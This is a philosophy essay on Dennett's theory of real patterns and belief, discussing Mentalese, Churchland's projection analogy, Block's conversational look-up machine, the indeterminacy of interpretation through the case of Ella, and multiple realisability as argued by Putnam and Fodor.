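In *True Believers*, Dennett took seriously the case for Mentalese, the theory that the brain represents things in a language of thought. The brain has a limited number of cells, yet people keep learning new words and theories almost without limit. Designers who try to build systems with such abilities find that handling ten per cent more inputs can make a system many times more complex. A human language avoids this problem by combining a limited stock of words into any number of sentences, and we know of no other system of representation that does so. The argument for Mentalese rests on this lack of a known alternative.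 Dennett thought that some loose version of the theory would turn out to be true, although every detailed model so far had run into the same rapid growth in complexity.

Dennett thought it was beyond reasonable doubt that human behaviour contains the pattern we describe in terms of beliefs. He denied that a pattern of roughly the same shape in the brain had to produce it. Someone can doubt the claim about the brain without doubting the claim about behaviour.

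### Edges that nobody drew

Churchland offered a different account of how speech is related to the brain. He compared a person's statement to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid. A tin can lit from the side casts a rectangular shadow, which carries some information about the can even though the can is not a rectangle. Likewise, Ann's statement "It's going to rain" may carry some information about the state of her brain even if nothing in her brain is structured like a sentence.

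Dennett accepted this account. He thought beliefs seem so definite partly because we have to express them in separate words. *True Believers* illustrates this with a joke in which a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" Most customers have no number in mind. If waiters always insisted on one, customers would learn to supply it, and someone who said "forty" might even feel cheated by thirty-nine, but the question would have created that precise desire.

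In *Real Patterns*, Dennett illustrated the idea with three more frames of dots. In the top frame, black dots are most common around five evenly spaced centres and gradually become rarer on either side, so there are no edges. He produced the other two frames from it by repeatedly applying a simple rule. A program picks three vertically adjacent dots at random and gives them all the colour of the majority. The bottom frame has black bars with visible edges.

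We can work out roughly why. Suppose 70% of the dots in a column are black. The chance that a strip of three contains at least two black dots is

0.7<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 0.3 = 0.784.

So after each strip has voted once, about 78% of the column will be black. In a column that starts at 30%, the share falls to about 22%. The table continues the calculation and treats the dots as independent in every round, which is only approximately right because dots that have voted together tend to match.

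| Black dots at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 78% | 88% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| 10% | 3% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

A slope from 70% to 30% has become a drop from 96% to 4%. The rule has no terms for edges or bars, and it never compares one column with the next.

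Someone who looked closely could tell the two sets of frames apart, because the program that starts from bar code nearly always puts its edges exactly at every tenth dot, while the voting often puts them a dot or so to one side. But Dennett thought it could be sensible to describe both as bar code, even for someone who knew how each was made. His compression test supports this, because describing the frames as bar code can save bits in either case.

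The frames show that a sharp pattern can arise without another sharp pattern hidden behind it, but they are not evidence that brains work by anything like voting. They also leave out how beliefs combine and lead to other beliefs, which is the feature of beliefs Fodor most wanted to explain.

### How the rivals could reply

Fodor could therefore reply that inner sentences explain much more than edges. Anyone who can think that Ann admires Bob can normally also think that Bob admires Ann. Gareth Evans proposed a general principle of this kind, the Generality Constraint. If you can think that lions are fierce and that zoos are noisy, you can also think that lions are noisy. We would expect this if thoughts consisted of parts that the brain could rearrange.

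In *Get Real*, Dennett accepted Evans's principle as an ideal that believers come close to, but he used it to argue against the view that beliefs are stored as sentences. His example was CYC, Douglas Lenat's computer system, which contained millions of hand-coded propositions and a program for drawing inferences from them. Dennett thought it was at least very hard for systems like CYC to satisfy the principle even approximately, and he concluded that believers must be organised in some other way. However, the failure of one kind of sentence store doesn't show that thoughts lack reusable parts. Fodor's argument gives us reason to expect such parts, but not to expect them to be arranged like words in a sentence.

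Finding sentences in a person's brain would not settle what that person believes. Fodor and Ernest Lepore supposed that we might discover that people who believe both "*p*" and "if *p*, then *q*" also believe "*q*" in 87% of cases. To count the cases, we would have to identify each belief without assuming that the person was rational. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, imagined trying this with a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire. If people ticked "true" for both premises and "false" for the conclusion, we would suspect that they had misunderstood one of the sentences. If they kept doing so after we had explained the sentences, we would doubt that they believed the premises.

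Fodor could suggest looking for the sentences in the "belief box" in an agent's head, but we would need a way to tell that box from a store of memorised sentences. An actor who has learned the part of Macbeth has "I have done the deed" in memory but does not believe it. To tell the two stores apart, we would have to see which sentences affected what the actor did and inferred outside the theatre. So even on Fodor's theory, an inner sentence counts as a belief partly because of its effects on behaviour.

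Answering Churchland requires a different argument. He agreed that folk psychology predicts people better than any other theory we have, but he expected neuroscience to overtake it, which Dennett thought was only a hunch. A complete description of the brain would certainly let us predict some of what we treat as noise when we talk about beliefs. So would a bit map, but nobody would give up a short description for one hardly shorter than the data.

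Churchland could answer that he never proposed a bit map, and that neuroscience may develop its own higher-level concepts. Descriptions using those concepts may turn out to be both shorter and more accurate than talk of beliefs. Dennett admitted that this was possible and offered to discuss the odds.

But a better pattern would not remove the old one. Newton's mechanics still shortens a table of planetary positions, even though Einstein's is better. To conclude that there are no beliefs, Churchland also has to assume that when we say "Ann believes that it will rain", we are claiming that she has a sentence-like state in her head. If we are, then finding only his many-dimensional solids there would show that we were wrong. Fodor could accept the assumption and expect sentence-like states to be found in the brain. Dennett rejects it, so he thinks neither discovery would decide whether Ann has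 beliefs.

One of Dennett's own stories helps Churchland. In it, a people say that having too many "fatigues" spoils your aim, and their children ask where fatigues go at night. Dennett thinks it would be silly to search the body for fatigues. But tired people do shoot badly, so talk of fatigues captures a pattern too. Churchland could ask why beliefs deserve more respect than fatigues. Dennett's best answer is that belief talk supports far more predictions, about far more kinds of behaviour. That is a difference of degree, and it gives us a reason to keep talking about beliefs but not to look for them inside the agent.

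### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that seems to show that what believers have inside matters, even if they don't need sentences in their heads and the intentional stance predicts them reliably and voluminously. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to anything anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

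Block described a machine that could hold a sensible hour-long typed conversation but that, in his view, "has the intelligence of a toaster". A large team of programmers goes through every conversation that two people could type in an hour, a vast but finite number because there are only so many words and so much time. They store the conversations in which the second speaker's contributions all make sense. To make the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and continues in the same way.

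He also worked out how big it would have to be. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, for the sake of the calculation, that 10<sup>15</sup> of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations,

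more than the number of particles in the universe.

A smaller version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the person might say. Only the person's fifty turns then add branches, which leaves 10<sup>750</sup> branches. Even if the person had only ten remarks to choose from at each turn, the tree would have 10<sup>50</sup> branches, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

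Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, anything with that capacity must be intelligent, whatever the laws of physics.

The machine is a problem for Dennett's definition of a believer too. Someone who knew Aunt Bertha could predict its replies to any number of questions by asking what she believes and wants. The pattern in its possible replies also passes the compression test. A human body contains fewer than 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, so even at a thousand bits per atom we could describe Aunt Bertha in fewer than 10<sup>32</sup> bits. If physics determines what she would say, a program that simulated her could print the whole tree of replies, given enough time. The tree therefore contains an extremely strong real pattern. The question is whether the machine has the beliefs we use to describe it.

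### Does it help to rule out look-up tables?

In 1978, Dennett replied to an early version of Block's paper. He suggested that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed.

Block seems to be right that this condition concerns how the machine produces its replies, so anyone who adds it has already conceded that behaviour is not enough. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it only requires a system to postpone the explosion long enough to get through a conversation, some version of his machine might pass. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail, since our brains may also use methods that would break down on long enough tasks.

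The danger to human beings is real, but it is harder to see how the machine could pass. Block suggested shrinking the machine by limiting its vocabulary to 850 words, or by combining a few trees with conversational tricks. The example of the ten remarks shows that a smaller vocabulary would not make a machine that relied on look-up alone small enough to build. A machine with enough tricks might be small enough, but it would no longer be a mere table, and we would have to look at the tricks before comparing it to a toaster.

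Block also imagined a machine that avoids the combinatorial explosion. It calculates the path of every elementary particle in your body and uses the results to control a robot that does whatever you would do. Simulating a second hour only means solving the same equations for longer. Block thought that this machine would not be doing philosophy when you were, but he admitted that he had not fully argued for this. Dennett has good reason to disagree, because if the chess player in the Game of Life is a real pattern in the cells, your thoughts should be a real pattern in the simulated particles. This argument does not extend to the look-up machine, which finds Aunt Bertha's answer without going through anything like the steps that led her to it.

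*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The machine could not tell you whether it was raining outside, and Block allowed that it would know nothing about recent events. But he also imagined a robot with a table for everything it could see and hear. He argued that an intelligent being could have eyes that produce pictures made of black and white dots, and that there are only finitely many sequences of such pictures in a given time. The robot could look out of the window and correctly say whether it was raining.

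Its table would be even larger. An eye with only a hundred dots, each either on or off, can produce 2<sup>100</sup> pictures, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Ten of these in a row can form about 10<sup>301</sup> sequences, so at ten pictures a second, the table would need far more entries than there are particles in the universe to cover one second of sight.

### Whose beliefs are they?

Block used a simpler case, which requires no impossible machine, to show that a performance can mislead us about the performer. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White in one game and Black in the other. He copies each grandmaster's move onto the other board, so that they are really playing each other. Block reported hearing that this had really happened. Anyone who treated Jones as a grandmaster would predict his moves very well. Once we know his method, we still use the intentional stance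 to predict the moves, but we attribute the beliefs about chess to his opponents.

A two-way radio also gives sensible replies whenever an intelligent person is at the other end, but that person has to hear the questions first. Block's look-up machine differs because its programmers finish their work before the conversation starts and never hear the questions.

Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body that behaves exactly like an ordinary person but is controlled by Martians from a distance. Suppose that they receive what its eyes and ears pick up and decide what it should do. When it says "I'm hungry" and walks to the fridge, the Martians know what is in the fridge, but perhaps nobody is hungry, because they are acting a part. If they replaced themselves with an enormous table of responses, we would have Block's robot with its table on another planet.

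The distance doesn't matter. If Ann's own brain were on Mars and moved her body by radio, the beliefs would still be hers. Dennett agreed that the skin is not an important boundary. He could also say that we predict more by including the Martians in the system we interpret. If they stop controlling the body, it will stop moving, and nothing about its apparent beliefs and desires would have led us to expect this. But then we have to find out what controls a body before we call it a believer, even if we can predict it from the intentional stance.

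In *Get Real*, Dennett responds to the look-up machine example by arguing that looking up an answer can itself be intelligent, because somebody has to do the thinking and it makes little difference when. Suppose we learned that Oscar Wilde lay awake for hours every night, inventing and memorising witty answers to questions somebody might ask. We might be disappointed, but the jokes would still be his. Navigators similarly carry tables to avoid doing difficult trigonometry at sea.

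This is a good answer to anyone who thinks looking things up is always mindless, but it doesn't show that Block's machine has a mind. Wilde wrote his own answers, while the machine is like someone who repeats Wilde's jokes. Dennett said that examining such a machine might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was. He was confident only that there must have been one, since in our world nobody gets a supply of good jokes by accident. Block had similarly said that all the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers.

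### The thermostat that grew up

In *True Believers*, Dennett connects behaviour more directly with what goes on inside. He begins with a thermostat that has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even this attributes too much to the thermostat, because nothing in it is specific to rooms or boilers. We could connect the same device to a tank to control the water level, or to an engine to control the speed of a train. We can say only that it "believes" that something is too much one way or the other.

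Now we improve it step by step. We give it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it they are cold. We add some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can infer that it is probably somewhere cold. We let it choose the fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition gives its internal states a larger role, because it can reach the same conclusion from more kinds of evidence and use that conclusion in more decisions.

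The improved device is much harder to move to another job. If we connected it to a train, its information about shivering people and fuel prices would no longer fit anything it did. Its states now suit only surroundings very like its present ones, and if those surroundings change, it detects the change and adjusts. Dennett thought we could now say it had beliefs about heat and about this room, though he found no "magic moment" at which this became true. He concluded that his apparently shallow test of belief puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer".

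Suppose the device has ten sensors with ten possible readings each. A table that lists what to do for every combination needs ten billion rows, and an eleventh sensor would increase this to a hundred billion. The designer can avoid such a table by having the device first work out from all the sensors whether the room is cold, and then use the answer in every decision about fuel, windows and the boiler. To add a sensor, the designer only has to connect it to the part that works out the answer.

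That part would have a state that many kinds of evidence can produce and many kinds of action depend on. We can naturally call this state the belief that the room is cold. This goes some way towards Fodor's view, because something inside the device now corresponds to the belief. But the state could be a voltage, or a pattern of activity spread over many components, and need not resemble a sentence.

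Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that the notion of a pattern is too weak for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to more physical ones. The thermostat example partly answers this objection by explaining why some kinds of mechanism could not produce a believer's behaviour. But it doesn't show which kinds do, or how to find a particular belief in a particular brain's mechanism.

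### Part of belief, or evidence for it?

Suppose that everything in our world that behaves like a believer has a suitably flexible organisation inside. We could treat that organisation as part of what belief is. Or we could say, as *True Believers* does, that being predictable as a believer is all there is to being one, and that the organisation is merely what it takes to be predictable in this way. On the second view, behaviour is evidence of the organisation, but a machine that behaved like a believer by looking up its responses would have beliefs, if such a machine could exist.

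In *Get Real*, Dennett declined to choose. He agreed with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust or jelly could not have beliefs, but when asked whether this "could not" was a matter of concepts or of natural laws, he answered that it was a "serious" necessity. He compared belief with magnetism. Magnets attract iron and have a certain alignment of tiny magnetic regions inside them. If we found something that attracted iron without this alignment, Dennett thought, physicists would have more important things to worry about than whether to call it a magnet, because their whole theory depends on the attraction and the alignment occurring together. A believer without the right sort of internal organisation would pose the same problem for his theory of mind.

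Dennett still had a reason to start from behaviour. William Gilbert classified magnets by what they did long before anybody understood their structure, and people likewise learned to predict one another long before anybody studied the brain. Dennett allowed that if scientists had found "belief boxes" in human heads and almost identical boxes doing nothing inside redwood trees, they would have wanted to explain the boxes first. Instead, they found that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. One person might recognise faces by a checklist of features and another by their overall shape. If they did equally well in every test, Dennett would see an interesting difference in their physiology but none in what they believed.

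Block accepted something very similar. He imagined Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He ruled out some mechanisms but did not require any particular one. In a note he added that if a cognitive structure explains why intelligent beings can respond sensibly, we should identify intelligence with that structure and not with the capacity to respond sensibly. This advice is hard to follow if Martians and humans have different structures, unless we describe what they share in very general terms.

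Dennett's comparison with magnets is a reasonable way to set aside the giant look-up table, which could not exist in our world, but it does not help with Jones, who could exist. Jones's moves fit the beliefs of a grandmaster, but we refuse to attribute those beliefs to him because of how he produces the moves. We treat this as an ordinary correction, not a threat to our theory of chess players, because we already understand "Jones believes that his queen is in danger" as a claim about what is guiding Jones.

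So at least a minimal condition on how behaviour comes about seems to be part of what belief is. Something in the system itself has to take account of the evidence and guide what the system does, rather than merely pass on the results of someone else's thinking. The improved thermostat meets this condition, and so would Block's Martians. Jones doesn't meet it for chess, though he does for many other things, including his belief that copying will work. The condition doesn't require Mentalese. It also doesn't make belief depend on the observer, since Nozick's Martians could trace what guides Jones's moves at least as well as we can.

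### What is the pattern made of?

So far we have assumed that we know what behaviour is. In *Pattern and Being* (1993), John Haugeland complained that Dennett was unclear about what the elements of his patterns were. In the frames, the elements are dots, and the black squares are features made of dots. Dennett had asked when the elements of a pattern are real, although nobody doubted that the dots were. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett admitted the slip and said he had meant to ask about the features.

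It is less obvious what corresponds to the dots when we talk about people. If the elements are beliefs, as they are in one of the diagrams in *Real Patterns*, finding a pattern in them can't show that beliefs are real, because we assumed they were from the start. Actions raise a similar problem, because we have to know something about Ann's intentions before we can record that she took an umbrella. She took it if she picked it up on purpose, but not if it caught on her sleeve. Only movements and sounds, which the cameras and microphones would record, are free of such assumptions.

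Haugeland also thought that Dennett used "pattern" in two senses, for an arrangement of elements and for something an observer can recognise. If every pattern has to be both, Haugeland argued, we would have to recognise the elements before we could recognise the pattern. Dennett replied that this does not follow. The written words "boat" and "coat" differ only in their first letter, but someone reading a distant sign about fishing may recognise the word "boat" before they can make out the "b". The word is still an arrangement of letters, even for a reader who could not have identified them separately.

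Haugeland's own view gives the larger pattern a bigger role. A participant in an online reading group, which Streetlight (2016) opened in *Reading for Feburary*, explains it in terms of standards that make things of a certain kind what they are. In chess, a piece of wood is a bishop because of the part it plays in a game with rules, and a salt cellar can replace a lost bishop. The game and its pieces depend on each other, so neither comes first. For beliefs, the standard is rationality. Nothing counts as the belief that it will rain unless it fits well enough with the person's other beliefs and with what the person does.

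Dennett can accept most of this. Chess notation would shorten a record of where the pieces of wood stood, just as it shortened the description of the glider streams. The wood exists before the game, even though the bishops don't. Movements and beliefs could be related in the same way.

But the compression test, unlike Haugeland's standards, does not let us count a departure from the pattern as the agent's mistake. Suppose a player moves a bishop straight ahead. In the record of positions, this is one more exception to list, like a wrong dot in a frame. Under the rules of chess, it is a mistake by the player. If Ann looks at the dark clouds, says that it is going to pour, and leaves her umbrella behind, we can treat this as noise in our description of her or say that she was careless. To say that she was careless, we have to hold her to a standard, and we cannot choose that standard by counting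 bits.

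## Can two conflicting interpretations of one person both be right?

When Ann says it is going to pour but leaves her umbrella behind, two friends may disagree about what she got wrong. One thinks she believed it would rain and was careless, while the other thinks she was exaggerating and never really believed it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argued that more evidence, however much we collected, might sometimes fail to show which friend is right, because the same behaviour could contain two different and equally real patterns.

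### Betting on a noisy series

Dennett begins with Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as bar code, and allows for many errors when deciding which odds to accept. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is harder to apply, but only 5% of his predictions fail. Brown says his pattern is more real and Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would have lost his money if his pattern were an illusion.

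Jones may even earn more than Brown. Suppose 30% of Jones's predictions fail, and each of them bets £1 at a time at even odds. On average, Jones gains 40p per bet and Brown gains 90p. But if Jones can place three bets while Brown is working out one, he earns £1.20 for every 90p Brown earns. The better method depends on how much time they have and how much errors cost, as it did with the three attitudes to noise.

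These two patterns do not conflict, though. Brown's rule adds to bar code without replacing it, so Brown can explain why Jones wins as often as he does. Conflicting patterns would have to be rivals, neither of which contains the other.

### Two readings of Ella

Jones and Brown next interpret a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but they idealise her in different ways and so sometimes make different predictions. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not.

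Suppose that each of them has made the same 100 yes-or-no predictions about her, with these results:

| | Jones right | Jones wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Brown right** | 60 | 15 |
| **Brown wrong** | 15 | 10 |

Jones and Brown are each right 75 times. They disagree 30 times, and each is right in 15 of those cases. If we saw only one disagreement in which Brown was right, we might think it refuted Jones, but Jones is right in just as many.

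Dennett applies this even to the prediction about suicide. If Ella does kill herself, Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise. Dennett thinks this is no more ad hoc than Brown treating his own mistakes about whether she would order steak or lobster as noise. The comparison is jarring, but an outcome's importance does not make it better evidence about the person's other beliefs. Brown would have been right about the suicide and Jones wrong, but it would remain open which of them gave the better account of her mind as a whole.

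One might object that the evidence would clearly favour Brown, at least in her last moments, and Dennett accepts this. He also accepts that enough detail might have revealed the outcome earlier, but says the interpreters could have used that detail only by dropping down to the design or physical stance. Any interpretation, including Brown's, would probably show signs of failure just before it failed.

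This reply works better for Ella's state of mind a week earlier than for the moment when she acted. Jones can admit that at the end she formed the intention to die, and still deny that she had wanted to all along. If he denied that she intended to die even as she acted, he would need a far-fetched story about what she thought she was doing. Dennett counts the need for such stories as a sign that an interpretation is simply wrong. His example is someone who insists that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil.

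### What could break the tie?

A tie over 100 predictions is weak evidence that the tie would last. Suppose Brown's interpretation is better, and he tends to win 60% of the disagreements. He would still have about an 18% chance of winning no more than 15 out of 30 disagreements. If they made 1,000 predictions and disagreed about 300, the chance that he won no more than half would be less than one in a thousand.

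We could also look for a pattern in the wins. If all of Brown's wins concerned Ella's family and all of Jones's concerned her work, a third interpreter could follow Brown on family and Jones on work, and would be right 90 times. Or one interpretation might do better in new kinds of situation, or fit better into a larger theory. Dennett allows that something like this may happen in many cases, but denies that it must happen in all.

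Bennett thinks Dennett makes interpretation sound too much like a matter of guesses and luck, with only very mild constraints. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry. It may want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If they always respond by climbing trees, the evidence supports both readings equally. But suppose they respond to news of a leopard in several ways, depending on where they are, and the monkey calls in all of these situations. Then all its calls get the others to respond appropriately to a nearby leopard, but only some get them to climb trees, which supports the first reading.

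Bennett deals similarly with an animal that catches flies but sometimes snaps up a piece of bark of the same size. We could say that it mistakes the bark for a fly, or that it just wants something small and dark. If it also hunts flies in other ways, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have reason to say that it mistook the bark for a fly.

Tests like these depend on varying the circumstances, and many of the relevant circumstances will never arise. To show that no fact favours either reading of Ella, we would therefore have to show that both account equally well for everything she actually does and for what she would have done if things had been different.

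Both interpretations can be right only if facts about her brain don't favour one of them either. If Fodor were right and her brain contained a sentence that expressed the intention, that sentence could settle the matter even though her behaviour did not. Dennett therefore made his claim conditional on Fodor's being wrong. Even without inner sentences, we might be able to find out what guides her. If Brown says she works late out of ambition and Jones says she is avoiding her family, we could ask whether losing all hope of promotion would send her home earlier. But perhaps both motives affect her, and nothing in her brain separates them quite as either interpreter does.

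Dennett claims that if nothing at all breaks the tie, there is no further fact about which beliefs Ella really has, not even one we can never discover. Bennett agrees, and thinks that if no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, we should not insist that one of the answers must still be right.

### Rabbits and thermometers

This claim is a version of the indeterminacy of interpretation, the thesis that rival interpretations of a person can fit all the facts, so that nothing makes one of them the correct one. The thesis goes back to the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example of a translator who knows nothing of the local language and hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits the evidence, but so does "undetached rabbit part",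 because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. The translator could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the local words for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a "yes" answer would fit both translations.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles a theory in physics either, yet we do not conclude that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, because rival translations remain even after we have chosen a complete physical theory and so fixed all the physical facts. He held that the physical facts fix all the facts, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

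Donald Davidson, Quine's student, accepted indeterminacy but thought it harmless. Air at 32° Fahrenheit is also at 0° Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Engel quotes Davidson as saying that whatever stays the same when we change scales is the fact of the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of his examples. We could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, as long as we also took "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true on either reading.

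Dennett thinks the analogy with temperature is flawed. A formula converts any Celsius reading into Fahrenheit, but no formula converts Brown's "she will" into Jones's "she won't". If one thermometer indicated that a pond would freeze and another that it would not, we would not say they merely used different scales.

Some of Davidson's own cases are less like a choice between temperature scales. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. These interpretations give her different beliefs, but both predict that she will call the next emerald "blue". So Davidson already allowed rival interpretations that attribute conflicting beliefs, and Dennett adds rivals that also predict different actions.

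Bennett thinks Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests. He argues that sentences have separately meaningful parts and thoughts do not, so the meanings of words could be quite definite even if thoughts were not. Ella's case supports him, because Jones and Brown could agree on the meaning of every word she has ever spoken and still disagree about whether she wants to die.

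### Rorty and the astrologers

If the choice between two patterns is sometimes up to us, perhaps the patterns exist only because we choose to see them. This is close to the view Dennett attributes to Richard Rorty, that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Rorty could say that belief talk seems to succeed because the people who use it encourage one another to think so. Dennett asks how Rorty would distinguish belief talk from astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett's own answer is that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others.

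Agreement among the players cannot fully explain the scores in our example. Two astrologers could agree about every prediction and still do no better than a coin toss. Jones and Brown often disagree, yet each is right 75 times out of 100. If every answer were as likely to be yes as no, someone guessing would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing that well.

Rorty (2010) offers a comparison that better serves his purposes in *Daniel Dennett on Intrinsicality*, where he asks when an explanation has to mention a thing and when it need only explain why people believe in it. The Copernicans, for instance, saw no need to account for any motion of the Sun, since they could explain why people believed it moved. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth can still predict sunrise, so successful prediction does not prove everything the predictor believes. But the predictions succeed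 because the Earth really does turn relative to the Sun. The Copernicans corrected the account of the pattern without showing that the pattern existed only in the observer's mind.

Dennett did not extend his doubts about Ella to every difficult question about people. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, replying to Rorty, he insisted that there is a fact about whether Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy, was in league with Jack Ruby, who then shot Oswald. He thought there is such a fact even if nobody ever discovers it, and that it does not depend on which story pleases which audience. Being in league with somebody is partly a matter of what both people believe and intend, so Dennett must think that at least some questions about intentions have definite answers that we may never know.

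### Can a realist accept a tie?

In *True Believers*, Dennett had already described cases in which no fact settles exactly what someone believes. A man in a bar rang a biologist to settle a bet and asked whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. It is hard to say whether he had really believed that rabbits are birds. People who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs raise the same difficulty. Dennett compared them to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody can draw a normal wiring diagram.

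He denied that this makes belief subjective, because it is an objective matter when and why there is no fact about what someone believes. Anyone who examines the amplifier will find it melted. Likewise, Jones's and Brown's scores are the same whoever adds them up, so if the tie is real, Nozick's Martians could check the scores and agree with humans that it is.

A realist can accept this more easily than the claim that both interpretations are right. Ella cannot both have wanted to die last week and not have wanted to. It would be better to say that neither interpretation is true of her where the two differ. The compression test gives this view some support. Recording the 100 outcomes one by one takes 100 bits. With either man's predictions and an ideal code for the exceptions, it takes about 81. If we use only the 70 predictions on which the men agree, it takes about 71, with about 41 for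 the exceptions among those 70 and 30 for recording the other outcomes one by one.

These figures leave out the length of the interpretations, so the advantage would matter only over a long record. Over such a record, the shortest of the three descriptions would be the one that attributes to Ella what Jones and Brown agree on and leaves the rest open. Their two patterns would still be real, because each saves bits. But a pattern can be real without Ella having every belief in it, and we should say this even if McAllister is right that all patterns are real.

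This solution works only if the rival interpretations agree about a great deal. Otherwise a realist would have little to believe about Ella. In *True Believers*, Dennett thought the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being was practically negligible. He credited John McCarthy with a comparison to secret codes. Three letters of code might stand for "cat" or "dog", but a long message is very unlikely to have two unrelated solutions that both make sense. Jones and Brown agree about most of Ella's beliefs, so her case is not a counterexample.

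David Lewis went further and denied that radical indeterminacy exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if two radically different interpretations met all our requirements, this would show only that we had not yet found all the requirements. No example could refute this position, so it is better as advice to keep looking for further requirements than as proof that they always exist. Dennett was still unpersuaded in 2018, writing that there can always be "a tie for first" between two interpretations.

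Fodor's kind of realist cannot accept such ties, because a sentence is either in the right part of Ella's brain or it is not. A realist who thinks having a belief depends on many partly independent dispositions should expect some unclear cases. Bennett calls Dennett's case for some indeterminacy unanswerable, but says he does not even have a suspicion about how much there is.

Bennett objects to the language of "stances", which he thinks makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is. Dennett's conclusion about Ella, that the choice of a pattern would be up to the observer, has the same effect. Jones and Brown can each choose which interpretation to use when placing bets, but neither can make it true that Ella wanted to die by choosing to describe her that way.

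## Does multiple realisability support higher-level kinds or break them up?

Ann and Ella may both believe that it will rain, although their brains differ in countless details. If an octopus or a machine could share the belief, the physical differences would be far greater. Some philosophers think this shows that psychology has kinds of its own, which physics could never supply. A kind here is a grouping that scientific laws are about, such as copper or acid. Other philosophers conclude from the same premise that "pain" and "belief" do not name scientific kinds, because the things we call pains or beliefs have too little in common.

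### Pain in an octopus

According to the identity theory, pain is a certain state of the brain, just as water is H2O. Hilary Putnam attacked this theory in a 1967 paper now known as *The Nature of Mental States*. The theory's defenders have to name a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam thought octopuses certainly feel pain, so the brains of mammals and molluscs would both have to be capable of this state. The theory also covers every other mental state, so it is false if even one of them has different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus.

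An identity theorist could reply that pain is the human state, or the octopus state, or any other state that turns out to realise it. Putnam dismissed this as too ad hoc to take seriously. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) points out that Putnam gave no reason for dismissing it, and credits Jerry Fodor with trying to supply one.

### One law above many

Ruth Millikan opens *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* with a simple case of one science reducing to another. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. They can then derive the cooks' law from the laws of chemistry.

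Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, asked whether economics or psychology could reduce to physics in this way. Suppose that a higher-level law states that *S* brings about *T*. To reduce it, we need physical kinds *P* and *Q* and three further laws:

1. Something is *S* if and only if it is *P*.
2. Something is *T* if and only if it is *Q*.
3. *P* brings about *Q*.

The first two are called bridge laws, because they connect the vocabularies of the two sciences.

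Fodor's example was Gresham's law, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. His argument did not depend on this law being true, since any true generalisation in economics would do. People can pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. Each payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, but a physical description covering them all would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or". The list would also have to include every form of money that people could have used but didn't, because a law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if all these matched a single physical kind.

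He therefore proposed a looser relation between the sciences, with one law above many:

| | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level law | *S* | *T* |
| Physical law 1 | *P*<sub>1</sub> | *Q*<sub>1</sub> |
| Physical law 2 | *P*<sub>2</sub> | *Q*<sub>2</sub> |
| … | … | … |
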